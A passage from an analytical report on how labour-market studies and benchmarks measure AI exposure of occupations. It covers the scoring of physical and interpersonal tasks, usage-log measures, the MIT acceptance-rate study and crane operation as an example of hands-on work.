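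The size of this gain depends on the strong assumption that 25% more time makes work 25% better. That is rarely true, and some work has little room to improve. If the other four tasks already succeed 95% of the time, perfecting them would raise the value by only 23%. The calculation also implies that the model could do the text work at 41% of the technician's former quality without lowering the total value, which is hard to believe if the text work includes the diagnosis. Extra time is more likely to help a consultant or a lawyer, whose advice may keep improving with more thought, than someone tightening a pipe fitting.

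Some cases fall between a plain sum and an O-ring. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task. They imagine machines with unlimited productivity doing cognitive work worth a third of the American economy. The economy's output then rises by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer, but more than triples at 0.75. Their calculation keeps the output of all other work fixed, so moving the freed workers to other tasks would add to the gain.

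These limits apply to output, not to employment or pay. If technicians become 25% more productive and the number of repairs stays the same, firms need a fifth fewer hours of their work, but if cheaper repairs bring in 25% more customers, firms need as many hours as before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that sum across tasks overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because automating some tasks can make the worker's remaining ones more valuable. Their result is theoretical, but past cases also show that exposure alone doesn't determine what happens to workers. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes a talk in which the economist David Autor compared taxi drivers, whose numbers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, with proofreaders, whose wages rose while their numbers fell.

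Workers in the same job can fare differently too. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model an occupation as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over one task in their model, time on the others grows proportionately. A technician who spent 20% of the day on text work, 60% on repairs and 20% with customers would then spend 75% on repairs and 25% with customers. This change suits a technician who is good with tools but hurts one whose strength was writing accurate quotes.

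### Redesigning the job

All these calculations assume the job stays the same, but firms can change the work so that the part a machine can't do is no longer needed. A boiler maker could install sensors that report pressures and temperatures, so that nobody has to visit to take readings. It could put the pump in a cartridge that the owner can replace. A service contract could authorise repairs in advance, so that nobody has to discuss whether to go ahead. In the example of 100 visits, removing the physical part would raise the limit from 50 to 80, and removing the interactive part as well would raise it to 90, leaving the text score as the only limit.

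The 25% limit also holds only if the rest of the job stays the same. If sensors and cartridges halved the 96 minutes that the technician spends on everything except text work, a repair would take 72 minutes instead of 120. If a model then did the text work instantly, the repair would take 48. Output per hour would be two and a half times the original, and most of the time saved would come from changes to the boiler.

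Firms have often done this. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The task is the same but the procedure is new, and nobody could have predicted the tractor by testing how well a machine handles a hoe. aleximas points to "dark warehouses", which are designed for machines from the start and run with very few people. Such changes may also become more attractive as automation advances. A firm that removes one of a worker's 20 tasks still has to pay someone to do the other 19, and it saves the whole wage only when it removes the last one. If so, firms have most reason to design away a physical task when it is all that keeps a job from being fully automated.

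Redesign can also change which tasks belong to which job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could broaden its radiologists' role so that they both advise other doctors and supervise the AI, or it could split this work between two specialists. A study that keeps the old job description would miss much of the effect on the people involved. Eloundou and colleagues had a related worry about their own exposure scores. They warned, as Lund and colleagues note, that it was unclear whether occupations break down entirely into tasks, and that their analysis would largely fail if occupations don't.

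The limit still holds for the work as people do it now. Boilers already in houses don't have the new sensors or cartridges, and somebody has to visit and repair them for as long as they remain in use, which can be a long time. A high text score is also no evidence that a redesign would work. The firm would have to test whether the sensors catch the faults and whether owners can change a cartridge without causing a leak.

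In some redesigns, the physical work only moves to other people. The owner now replaces the pump, and factory workers assemble the cartridge. This work is no longer part of the technician's job, so calculations about technicians leave it out, but a machine that can't handle objects still can't do it.

Some parts of a task are hard to design away because they are what the customer is paying for. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some kinds of work for decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. A care home could automate the notes and the medication schedule and redesign the building, but the patient would still need someone to respond to them. A system that couldn't do that would fail at the task however well it scored on written questions about dementia.

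## How exposure studies treat physical and interpersonal tasks

The time-weighted sum requires an exposure score for every task in an occupation, including fitting a boiler pump and sitting with a confused patient at night. A language model can do neither in writing, so researchers who build exposure indexes must decide how to score such tasks, or whether to score them at all. Their choices differ and can change the number of workers counted as exposed by tens of millions.

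### Halving the time of a task

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a worker needs by at least half at equal quality. Quality is equal if the recipient of the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Human annotators and GPT-4 applied four labels to O*NET's tasks and work activities.

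| Label | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model can't halve the time | Repairing processing equipment after an inspection |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve it | Translating text |
| E2 | Extra software built on the model could halve it | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
| E3 | The model and an image system together could halve it | Reading text from PDFs |

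The main measure, β, gives a task 1 point for E1, half a point for E2 or E3, and nothing for E0. An occupation's β is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

Annotators had to imagine a worker with a laptop, a microphone and speakers, but no other physical tools. The equipment repair is E0 because more than half of the task requires hands. This follows from the threshold. If the text part takes a share s of the time and a model makes it k times as fast, then

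share of time saved = s × (1 − 1/k)

Even a model that does the text part of a task instantly can't cut the total time by 50% unless that part takes at least half the time. If the model makes the text part ten times as fast, that part has to take about 56% of the time.

Text work was only 20% of the earlier boiler repair, so the repair would be E0. If all of the technician's tasks had the same mix, the occupation would score zero, even though the technician could complete 25% more repairs if a model did the text work instantly. The threshold can also make exposure look larger than it is. A task that a model shortens by exactly half scores a full point, so an occupation could score 1 while people still did half the work. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it partly because annotators could interpret it easily.

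The labels also depend on how O*NET words its tasks. A single statement that covers diagnosing and replacing a part would probably be E0, but the diagnosis might be E1 if O*NET listed it separately. The human annotators mostly labelled work activities that several occupations share, usually without knowing which ones. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations, so one label can't be right for both.

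Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks under any of the measures. The list is plausible, but it shows only that no task in these occupations reached the threshold. A motorcycle mechanic might still save some time by asking a model about a fault.

### In-person work and negotiation

The instructions treat interpersonal work less consistently than physical work. A task that requires "a high degree of human interaction", such as an in-person demonstration, is labeled E0, but negotiating a contract is labeled E2. The stated reason is that each side could write out its point of view and a model could then resolve the dispute, although many people would have to accept the new tool. The half point is therefore for a redesigned negotiation in which text replaces the interaction. The label doesn't depend on whether a model could negotiate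 with someone who changes their demands halfway through.

Eloundou and colleagues found that humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating the exposure of tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and counselling, where human judgement or empathy is the norm.

"GPTs are GPTs" also compares β with the importance of O*NET's basic skills and programming. With the other skills in the comparison held constant, occupations where Active Listening is most important have a β about 0.21 higher than those where it is least important. This doesn't contradict SAFI's low score for the skill, because neither result comes from a test of listening to a person. The higher β may have more to do with manual work, which the comparison doesn't account for. Jobs where listening matters little are often manual, and manual tasks are mostly E0.

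### Relatedness without a test

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, start from O*NET's 52 abilities instead of its tasks. They chose ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and playing strategy games, and surveyed online workers about how each one relates to each ability. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten relatedness scores:

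Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the relatedness of application i to ability j. The exposure of occupation k is then a weighted average over the abilities:

exposureₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L and I are O*NET's ratings of the level and importance of the ability in that occupation.

In an invented occupation with only two abilities, Written Comprehension has an exposure of 6, a level of 3 and an importance of 4, so its weight is 3 × 4 = 12. Manual Dexterity has an exposure of 1, a level of 2 and an importance of 2, so its weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The occupation scores (6 × 12 + 1 × 4) / 16 = 4.75. Dexterity lowers the score a little, but the high exposure of reading keeps it high, even if every task requires the worker to use their hands.

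An occupation scores high if people think that AI applications are closely related to the abilities it needs, whether or not any system can do the work, because the formula includes no measure of performance. The index does include dexterity, stamina and hearing, which SAFI leaves out. But none of O*NET's four groups of abilities is social, so Persuasion and Negotiation enter the index only indirectly, through abilities such as understanding speech.

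The choice between tasks and abilities affects the results. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier version of this index, alongside several other measures, they found little relationship. They suggest that linking AI to workers' abilities gives a different view of an occupation than adding up its tasks does.

### Removing physical work at the start

Other researchers exclude some tasks before they measure anything. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers about which of their tasks they would like AI agents to take over. They define an agent as a system that can use software to carry out a task in several steps, and they exclude physical actions. They kept only tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. The study's 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts rated 844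 of these tasks.

Shao and colleagues found that workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the computer tasks that met the study's conditions, which is not a share of all American work. They also conclude that interpersonal skills are becoming more important as agents take over information processing. They base this on tasks that people can do at a computer, so it includes little of the interpersonal work of, say, a bartender or a home carer.

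Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, keep physical tasks in the data but score them as zero. Their index estimates how easily developers could train a model on a task by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and gets a reward for good results. An AI model first decides whether each task needs a physical body. Those that do, 43.9% of the scored tasks, get a zero. The model rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily software could check the result, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 100. The index doesn't cover robots, though other researchers have built indices that do.

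An occupation's score can be very different depending on whether a study drops physical tasks or scores them as zero. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, four of them physical, and the other six average 60, it scores 60 when the physical tasks are dropped and 36 when they count as zero.

The zeros can also inflate the correlation between two indices. Across all occupations, the correlation between the reinforcement learning index and GPT-4's version of β is 0.912. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink included only tasks that pass the gate, it fell to 0.379. The correlation with the human annotators' β fell from 0.854 to −0.102. Much of the original correlation therefore came from physical tasks, which score low on both indices. A high correlation between exposure indices is weak evidence that either is accurate for other tasks.

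There is no similar gate for interpersonal work. Mental health counsellors and family therapists score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, although the scoring guide gives psychotherapy outcomes as an example of something hard to verify. This is probably partly because the many zeros for physical tasks pull the median down. By contrast, counsellors have below-average exposure on Eloundou and colleagues' measures, where in-person interaction can make a task E0.

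Power plant operators and air traffic controllers also score high on the reinforcement learning index and low on β. They control physical systems mostly through instruments and screens rather than by hand, so much of their work passes the gate even though it involves little text. The score only estimates how suitable the work is for training, and nobody tested a model on running a power plant.

### GDPval's digital occupations

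*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, did test models on work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, in 44 occupations. The benchmark isn't text-only, because the tasks can include spreadsheets, photographs, audio and video, and the result might be a slide deck. As in a set of evaluations from MIT, experienced workers judge the models' output. GDPval's graders compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which.

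Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine largest sectors of the American economy and chose the five mainly digital occupations in each that pay the most in total wages. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Up to 40% of an included occupation's weighted tasks could therefore be non-digital, but the benchmark leaves out manual work, as well as tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software.

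The prompt for each remaining task contains everything the model needs, and the model submits its work once, with no questions or replies. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people at work often have to find out what the task is. In a separate experiment, models did worse when the prompt gave less context.

In the 2025 results, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of the 220 public tasks. That model is now old, but even a far higher score from a newer one wouldn't measure the physical and interactive parts of these jobs, because the test leaves them out.

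Adding occupations to a benchmark doesn't necessarily add their physical or interpersonal tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks in the style of GDPval that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44. The new tasks come with more files and take longer, with a median of 4 hours of expert work compared with 2.34 for GDPval. One of the new occupations is environmental scientist, but the source files include environmental monitoring data, so someone else has already taken those readings.

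### What 43 agent benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks with the distribution of work in the United States. They used a language model to match the tasks to O*NET's occupational groups and work activities. The benchmarks focus mostly on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment.

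Only two of the 43 benchmarks are physical, and one of those takes place in a simulation. Together they have 490 tasks, or 0.7% of the total. Two other benchmarks are social, with 3,900 tasks, or 5.4%. These percentages depend heavily on a few very large benchmarks, one with more than 20,000 tasks, so the count of two out of 43 may be the better guide. Wang and colleagues conclude that interacting with others gets minimal coverage, although it is part of most jobs.

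Many of the robotics benchmarks that Wang and colleagues found were hard to match to occupational tasks, because they test single movements, such as grasping or pushing, or set the goal with an image instead of written instructions. The low figure for physical work therefore does not show that researchers neglect robots, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about their results for this kind of work.

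They also found that the benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the work activities, which seems to conflict with the previous figure. But an activity counts as covered if just one task matches it, and many of O*NET's activities can be either digital or physical. For example, a task about photographs of a bridge could count as coverage of inspecting structures. GDPval alone covers 58.5% of the activities, more than any other benchmark in the study, even though it leaves out manual work and communication between people.

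Benchmarks also underrepresent some work that is mostly digital. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check, which would also make most interpersonal tasks less likely to be included.

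### What usage logs leave out

Researchers can look at what people use AI for instead of judging what it could do. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combine Eloundou and colleagues' β with records of how people use Claude to create a measure they call observed exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up an estimated 94% of the tasks based on β, whereas observed exposure is 33%.

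This gap doesn't mean that people use Claude for only a third of those tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the formula for a single task:

observed exposure = (1 if enough work use, otherwise 0) × (1 if β is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × a

Enough use means at least 100 records. The factor a is 0.5 if people only work on the task together with Claude, and it rises to 1 if they hand it over completely. If people used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would be 50%. A figure of 33% could therefore mean use on anywhere from 33% to 66% of the work, weighted by time.

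The β condition also affects physical and in-person work. If annotators labelled a task E0 in 2023, its observed exposure is zero however often people now use Claude for it. This excludes only 3% of recorded use, but it means that observed exposure can't be used to detect labels that were wrong or have gone out of date.

About 30% of American workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Anthropic also lists operating farm machinery and representing clients in court among the tasks AI cannot yet do. Claude's usage logs support only the narrower claim that Claude users rarely or never did these things with Claude. The logs don't cover self-steering tractors or lawyers who prepare with another company's product. When a mechanic asks Claude about an engine, the log contains the conversation but not whether the repair worked.

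Low AI use in an occupation doesn't show low demand for automation. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in an earlier set of records.

### Face-to-face work and the count of exposed workers

To measure how much such choices matter, Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models label all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET, using updated instructions that assume an agent that can browse the web and use office software. Under these instructions, a task is E0 if more than half of it is physical or depends on in-person interaction that text or software can't replace.

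The models labelled every task twice, once with only a description of the job and the task, and once with added context. The context included news and research about AI, and O*NET survey results about the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion and how important it is to be exact or accurate. The models also had to divide the task into steps and base the label on the steps that take the most time.

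The number of workers in occupations with an exposure above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million without the context to 39.0 million with it. Mouchel and colleagues added all of the context at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from face-to-face work and accuracy. The news articles or the division into steps could have caused most of it.

Individual labels do suggest that in-person work affects the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues label flight attendants' announcements of delays E1, presumably because a model can write the announcement, but these are E0 in the new index. Phlebotomists' explanations to patients of how they will take blood also move from E1 to E0. For lawyers, presenting a case to a judge and jury moves from E2 to E0, while writing legal briefs moves up from E2 to E1. O*NET's face-to-face rating can't explain this difference because it describes the whole occupation, so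 it is the same for both tasks.

The scores of some occupations fall drastically, from 0.96 in the 2023 data to 0.21 for court reporters and from 0.48 to 0.05 for general paediatricians. Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted this version of the index to match Claude use, so the context isn't the only reason for the fall. Scores also depend heavily on the system that the raters imagine. Software that transcribes speech already exists, and a study of that technology might rank court reporters near the top.

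The context seems to have lowered the scores of physical tasks without making the index better at distinguishing them from other tasks. It raised the share of physical tasks with a score of 0.10 or less from 68.5% to 83.5%. But the chance that a randomly chosen non-physical task scores higher than a physical one fell slightly, from about 92% to 89%.

For negotiation and similar tasks, an even more important choice is how much weight to give tasks that need software nobody has built yet. Eloundou and colleagues give them half a point, and Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of exposed workers with other weights.

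| Points for E2 and E3 | Workers above 0.5, 2023 labels | Workers above 0.5, new labels with context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The new index finds more exposed workers than the old one in the first two rows and fewer in the last. Mouchel and colleagues point out that evidence about AI can't settle how many points to give unbuilt software, because that depends on what the index is for. A government planning next year's retraining might count only software that exists, while one planning for the next decade could reasonably count some unbuilt software too.

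Even under the new labels, 159 of the 1,288 tasks with observed exposure above zero have scores in the E0 range. One is interviewing people and keeping track of their responses, which all seven models labelled E0. People may use Claude for the record-keeping and still do the interview themselves, which would save some time, but less than half. Mouchel and colleagues also warn that their news sources cover office work much better than physical work. A low score for a manual job may therefore reflect a lack of reports about AI in that job. They say such a score is not evidence that the work is safe from change.

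### Separate scales for language, people and objects

Most of these indices give each occupation a single score, so a high score for paperwork can hide a low one for everything else. The *AI Capability Indicators*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced in June 2025, instead rate AI on nine separate scales, including language, social interaction, vision and manipulation (handling objects). Each scale has five levels, with the most demanding human abilities at the top. The 2025 edition placed AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for both social interaction and manipulation. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so at least the language rating is probably out of date.

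Because the OECD rates these abilities on separate scales, progress in language doesn't raise the rating for manipulation. Suppose that helping a patient out of bed required level 3 in language and level 4 in both social interaction and manipulation. A system with the 2025 ratings would meet the language requirement but fall short on the other two, even if its language rating rose to level 5. As in the boiler example, the weakest part limits the whole task, although the OECD's levels are expert judgements, not success rates. To apply them to a job, someone also has to decide which levels the job requires, and O*NET's level ratings use a different scale.

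## Why models score higher on repair tasks than on legal ones

Experienced workers accepted 69.0% of language models' answers to tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, and 68.4% in construction, but only 49.8% in law. These figures come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT's FutureTech group. They are surprising because legal work is mostly reading and writing, while a language model can't fit a pump or pour concrete.

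The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 O*NET tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. About 12,000 workers gave more than 60,000 ratings. Overall, they judged 60% of answers usable without edits (the acceptance rate). Mertens and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI improves suddenly on a few tasks at a time or gradually on many, and they found gradual improvement across most kinds of work. The gap between repair and legal scores has more to do with how they turned O*NET's tasks into questions a model could answer.

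### From an O*NET task to a written scenario

Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 O*NET tasks. They had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model would save an average worker on each task, and kept those with an estimated saving of at least 10%. This left 11,768 addressable tasks, or 62.6%.

The 10% threshold is low, a fifth of the one Eloundou and colleagues used. By this standard the earlier boiler repair, which was 20% text work, is addressable even though a language model can't do the rest. A repair task could therefore enter the study solely because of its text work. GPT-4 might still have classified the boiler repair as not addressable, because its instructions list hands-on equipment repair as an example of a task with little or no saving.

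GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each addressable task, each a self-contained work request of up to about 150 words. It rejected any scenario that required an action or an output other than text, left out necessary information, or didn't represent a meaningful portion of the O*NET task. A scenario could ask a model to draft an email, for example, but not to send it. Mertens and colleagues dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 couldn't produce enough valid scenarios after repeated attempts.

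Requiring a written answer can change the task. One of O*NET's teaching tasks is to assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside class. In the scenario for this task, a student with dyslexia has missed a seminar and has to revise a 1,200-word literary analysis by the next day. The student prefers structured outlines and colour-coded feedback. The model has to outline how it would run a 30-minute video session, including a close reading of one stanza and a checklist for afterwards.

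The scenario tests only the planning part of the O*NET task, which is to assist students. A good outline is useful, and many tutors would write one, but the test has no student who might misunderstand the explanation, lose interest or turn out to have a different problem from the one in the prompt.

Other tasks lose much less when reduced to text. When a waiter prepares itemised bills, the text part is almost the entire task, and a reader can check it with a calculator. The scenario lists one table's orders, discounts and tax rates and asks for three separate bills. One model put $6 for half a plate of calamari on each of two bills, although the happy-hour price for the whole plate was $6. The worker who rated the answer noticed errors in it.

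Mertens and colleagues tried to catch scenarios that strayed too far from their tasks. Their instructions to GPT-5 give the example of a home health aide who helps clients with bathing, eating and dressing. According to the instructions, writing a procedure for assisting clients with eating covers 0 to 10% of that task, because the work is direct physical care. For a technical writer who produces software documentation, drafting a user manual covers 90 to 100%.

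This check should have removed the worst mismatches. Still, a scenario had to cover only a meaningful portion of its task, and a language model estimated the coverage. Workers could also reject a scenario as unrealistic or unrepresentative and get a new one. But a tutor could reasonably call the video session representative because tutors do meet such students, even if an outline is only part of the job.

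After approving a scenario, each worker rated answers to it from five models. Answers could be up to 700 words, and the models couldn't ask questions. The workers reported at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that the answers came from AI. They rated how a manager would view each answer, from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the answer was minimally sufficient without edits, and Mertens and colleagues counted scores of 7 or more as accepted.

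### Multiplying by the addressable share

The 69.0% for repair is therefore a share of answers about addressable tasks, and most manual work never reached the workers. To compare whole job families, which are O*NET's broad groups of occupations, the tasks that GPT-4 screened out have to count as well. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, do this as a side calculation in a paper about robots:

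share of all tasks done acceptably = addressable share × acceptance rate

| Job family | Addressable share | Acceptance rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | about 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |

The addressable share for construction is calculated from the other two figures. About 18 of every 100 construction tasks are addressable, and models do 12 acceptably. In law, 85 of every 100 are addressable and models do 42 acceptably. Models therefore do a much larger share of all legal tasks acceptably, even though their acceptance rate on addressable tasks is lower in law.

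Of the 22 job families, computer and mathematical work has the highest product of addressable share and acceptance rate, at 52%, and construction has the lowest. Sartor and colleagues note that almost all of this spread comes from the addressable share, which varies by a factor of five. The acceptance rate varies much less and is lowest for law and highest for repair.

The product for repair is probably low too. The products rank in much the same order as an index that links language models to workers' abilities (rank correlation 0.91), and repair is fourth from the bottom on that index, just above farming.

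### When part of a task counts as all of it

Sartor and colleagues describe the product as the share of a job family's tasks that language models complete without human edits. That description is probably too generous for tasks that are only partly text. GPT-4 sorted tasks into bands by how much time a model would save, and the lowest band that counted as addressable was 10% to 25%. By GPT-4's estimate, then, a worker using a model on a task in this band would still need at least 75% of the original time. Yet if the worker judging the model's answer to the scenario accepts it, the whole task counts as complete in the product.

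If the scenarios for those 12 construction tasks cover half of each task on average, the models have done the equivalent of six whole tasks out of 100, not 12. Nobody has measured how much of each task the scenarios cover. Adjusting for coverage would probably lower the construction figure more than the legal one, because a scenario about drafting a contract clause can be close to the task itself, though legal work also includes appearing in court and interviewing clients.

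The scenarios also include all the necessary information. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that getting this information to a model at work may be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. A builder, for example, may have to go to the site and measure a wall. The product also does not account for how long each task takes.

Other features of the calculation make its result too low. The acceptance rates average over all 41 models, some of which were already old. Sartor and colleagues note that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the whole pool, and today's models are better still. If acceptance in construction rose in the same proportion, its product would rise from 12% to 14%. The screen was also based on a text-only model, so a current model that can examine a photograph of a cracked beam might help with more tasks.

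### Other reasons for the high repair scores

Multiplication removes the apparent conflict between repair and law, but it doesn't explain why the acceptance rate for repair is 19 percentage points higher. The screen removes most of the manual tasks in repair, which may leave mainly the easiest written work, such as orders, service records and routine troubleshooting. In law, it removes only 15% of tasks, so the difficult analysis remains.

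The repair scenarios may also be easier than the legal ones. Mertens and colleagues told GPT-5 to match each scenario to the occupation's usual training and to use plain language for manual and vocational jobs. They also suggested shorter scenarios for simple vocational tasks. These instructions make sense for imitating ordinary work, but they don't ensure that repair and legal scenarios are equally hard. The March 2026 version of the study fits this explanation. Acceptance was around 70% in transport and production as well as in repair and construction, and around 53% in management and engineering.

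Task length can't explain much of the gap. Across all the ratings, the acceptance rate starts at 60% and falls about 7 percentage points with each tenfold increase in task length. At that rate, legal tasks would have to take roughly 1,000 times as long as repair tasks for length to explain the whole gap. But tasks can be difficult in other ways, such as when a short legal question depends on a single exception that a model overlooks.

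Another explanation is that the graders had different standards. Mechanics rated the answers about repair and lawyers rated the answers about law, so if lawyers are stricter, the acceptance rate for law would be lower even if the answers were equally good. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, examined 45,796 ratings from the same survey and found that each answer had only one worker rating, so the data can't show whether a low rating reflects a weak answer or a strict grader.

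Lyu and Thompson give an example of how much a grader's strictness could matter. A worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a second grader rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the summaries identically, but the worker accepts three of them and the second grader accepts none. When Lyu and Thompson had AI models grade a sample of the survey's answers in 33 set-ups, acceptance ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. An acceptance rate can therefore change enormously while the answers stay the same, though this is not evidence that lawyers are stricter than mechanics.

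The ratings are also too noisy to compare individual occupations, such as electricians and paralegals. Lyu and Thompson estimated how consistently one half of the ratings would reproduce the occupation averages from the other half, and found a reliability of 0.093, where 1 would be perfect. Averages for whole job families are probably steadier because they use more ratings.

Mistakes may also be harder to see in the trades. A lawyer reading a contract clause sees the finished product, while a mechanic reading a plan for finding a fault can judge whether it sounds right, but nobody in the study tried the plan on a machine. Some wrong diagnoses could therefore have passed as acceptable. Lyu and Thompson also found that a formula using only an answer's length and its position in the list correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 59% of the time, compared with 66% for the best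 AI grader. Longer answers may tend to be better, or workers may respond to length itself.

Chance made the gap look larger at first. In the March version, acceptance was 72.5% for repair and 46.8% for law, a difference of 26 points. But the repair figure came from only 120 ratings, covering about 24 scenarios, since each worker rated five answers to a scenario. The gap shrank to 19 points in the larger July sample, so it seems to be real. Mertens and colleagues also warn that their early sample had too few manual workers, and that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate.

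The most likely of these explanations seems to be that the study selected easier written work for the repair tasks, because this follows from how it chose its tasks. Testing this would require several ratings of each answer and a measure of how much of the original task each scenario covers. Researchers could also try a few of the repair plans on real machines.

### The forecast for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. They fitted a curve to 31,596 ratings of models that were among the best when released:

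ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀T + 0.411 × R

Here p is the chance that a worker accepts the answer, T is the number of minutes the task takes a person, and R is the model's release date in years after the start of 2023. Each extra year multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.5. For a task that takes two and a half hours, the formula gives about 70% for a model released in August 2025 and 93% for one released at the start of 2030.

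The projection assumes that progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, since computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up and algorithms may improve more slowly. But progress could also speed up, so the projection is a fast scenario rather than a strict upper limit. A different formula that fits the existing ratings equally well could also give noticeably different dates, because the forecast depends on the far end of the curve.

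The study covers only addressable tasks, presented as self-contained scenarios with written answers. An answer counts as a success if it is minimally sufficient. When the standard was average human quality, the models completed only about 50% of addressable tasks, according to Sartor and colleagues. Even a 97% success rate leaves three bad answers in every hundred, and someone has to find them if mistakes have serious consequences.

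The forecast doesn't cover the 37.4% of tasks that GPT-4 screened out or the physical and interactive parts of the remaining tasks, which together make up most of the work in construction. If acceptance in construction rose from 68.4% to 97% and the addressable share stayed the same, the product of the two would increase from 12% to only about 17%. In law, the same acceptance rate would raise it from 42% to 82%. Further gains in construction would require systems that can do some of the other 82% of tasks.

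## Operating machines and working by hand

Crane operators on American construction sites usually have to pass a written test and a practical test under *Operator training, certification, and evaluation*, a regulation from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The written test covers what the controls do, how to calculate whether the crane can lift a load and how to respond if the crane touches a power line. The practical test checks whether the operator can recognise faults by sight and sound, manoeuvre the crane, apply the load chart and shut the machine down safely. The employer must also check that the operator can do the lifts the job involves. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift)* similarly requires practical training and a workplace evaluation as well as formal instruction.

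A text-only benchmark can include only the written test, and SAFI's score for Operation and Control comes from prompts of that kind.

### One lift, step by step

Suppose a crane operator has to move a bundle of steel beams from a truck to the third floor of a building. A prompt can state that the bundle weighs 2 tonnes and include the crane's load chart, which gives the most the crane can lift at each radius (the horizontal distance from its centre of rotation to the load). If the limits are 3 tonnes at 10 metres and 1.8 tonnes at 15 metres, a model can work out that the crane can hold the beams at 10 metres but not at 15. Because the prompt states the weight, the model does not have to find out what the bundle really weighs. On site, the delivery note may be wrong, or a beam may be caught on the truck, and the operator has to notice this as the cable tightens.

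The operator also has to judge distances. A prompt can give the distance from the crane to the landing point as 12 metres and from the load's path to a scaffold as 1 metre. These numbers replace the view from the cab, which changes as the crane turns. Far Vision and Depth Perception each have a rating of 72 out of 100 in *Crane and Tower Operators*, a list of O*NET's ability ratings for the occupation.

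To start the turn, the operator has to move a lever by the right amount. A prompt can include advice to start gently, but "gently" doesn't specify how far to move the lever. The right amount depends on the machine, the load and the wind, and operators find it by moving the lever a little and watching the response. Control Precision, the ability to adjust controls quickly and repeatedly to exact positions, has a rating of 78.

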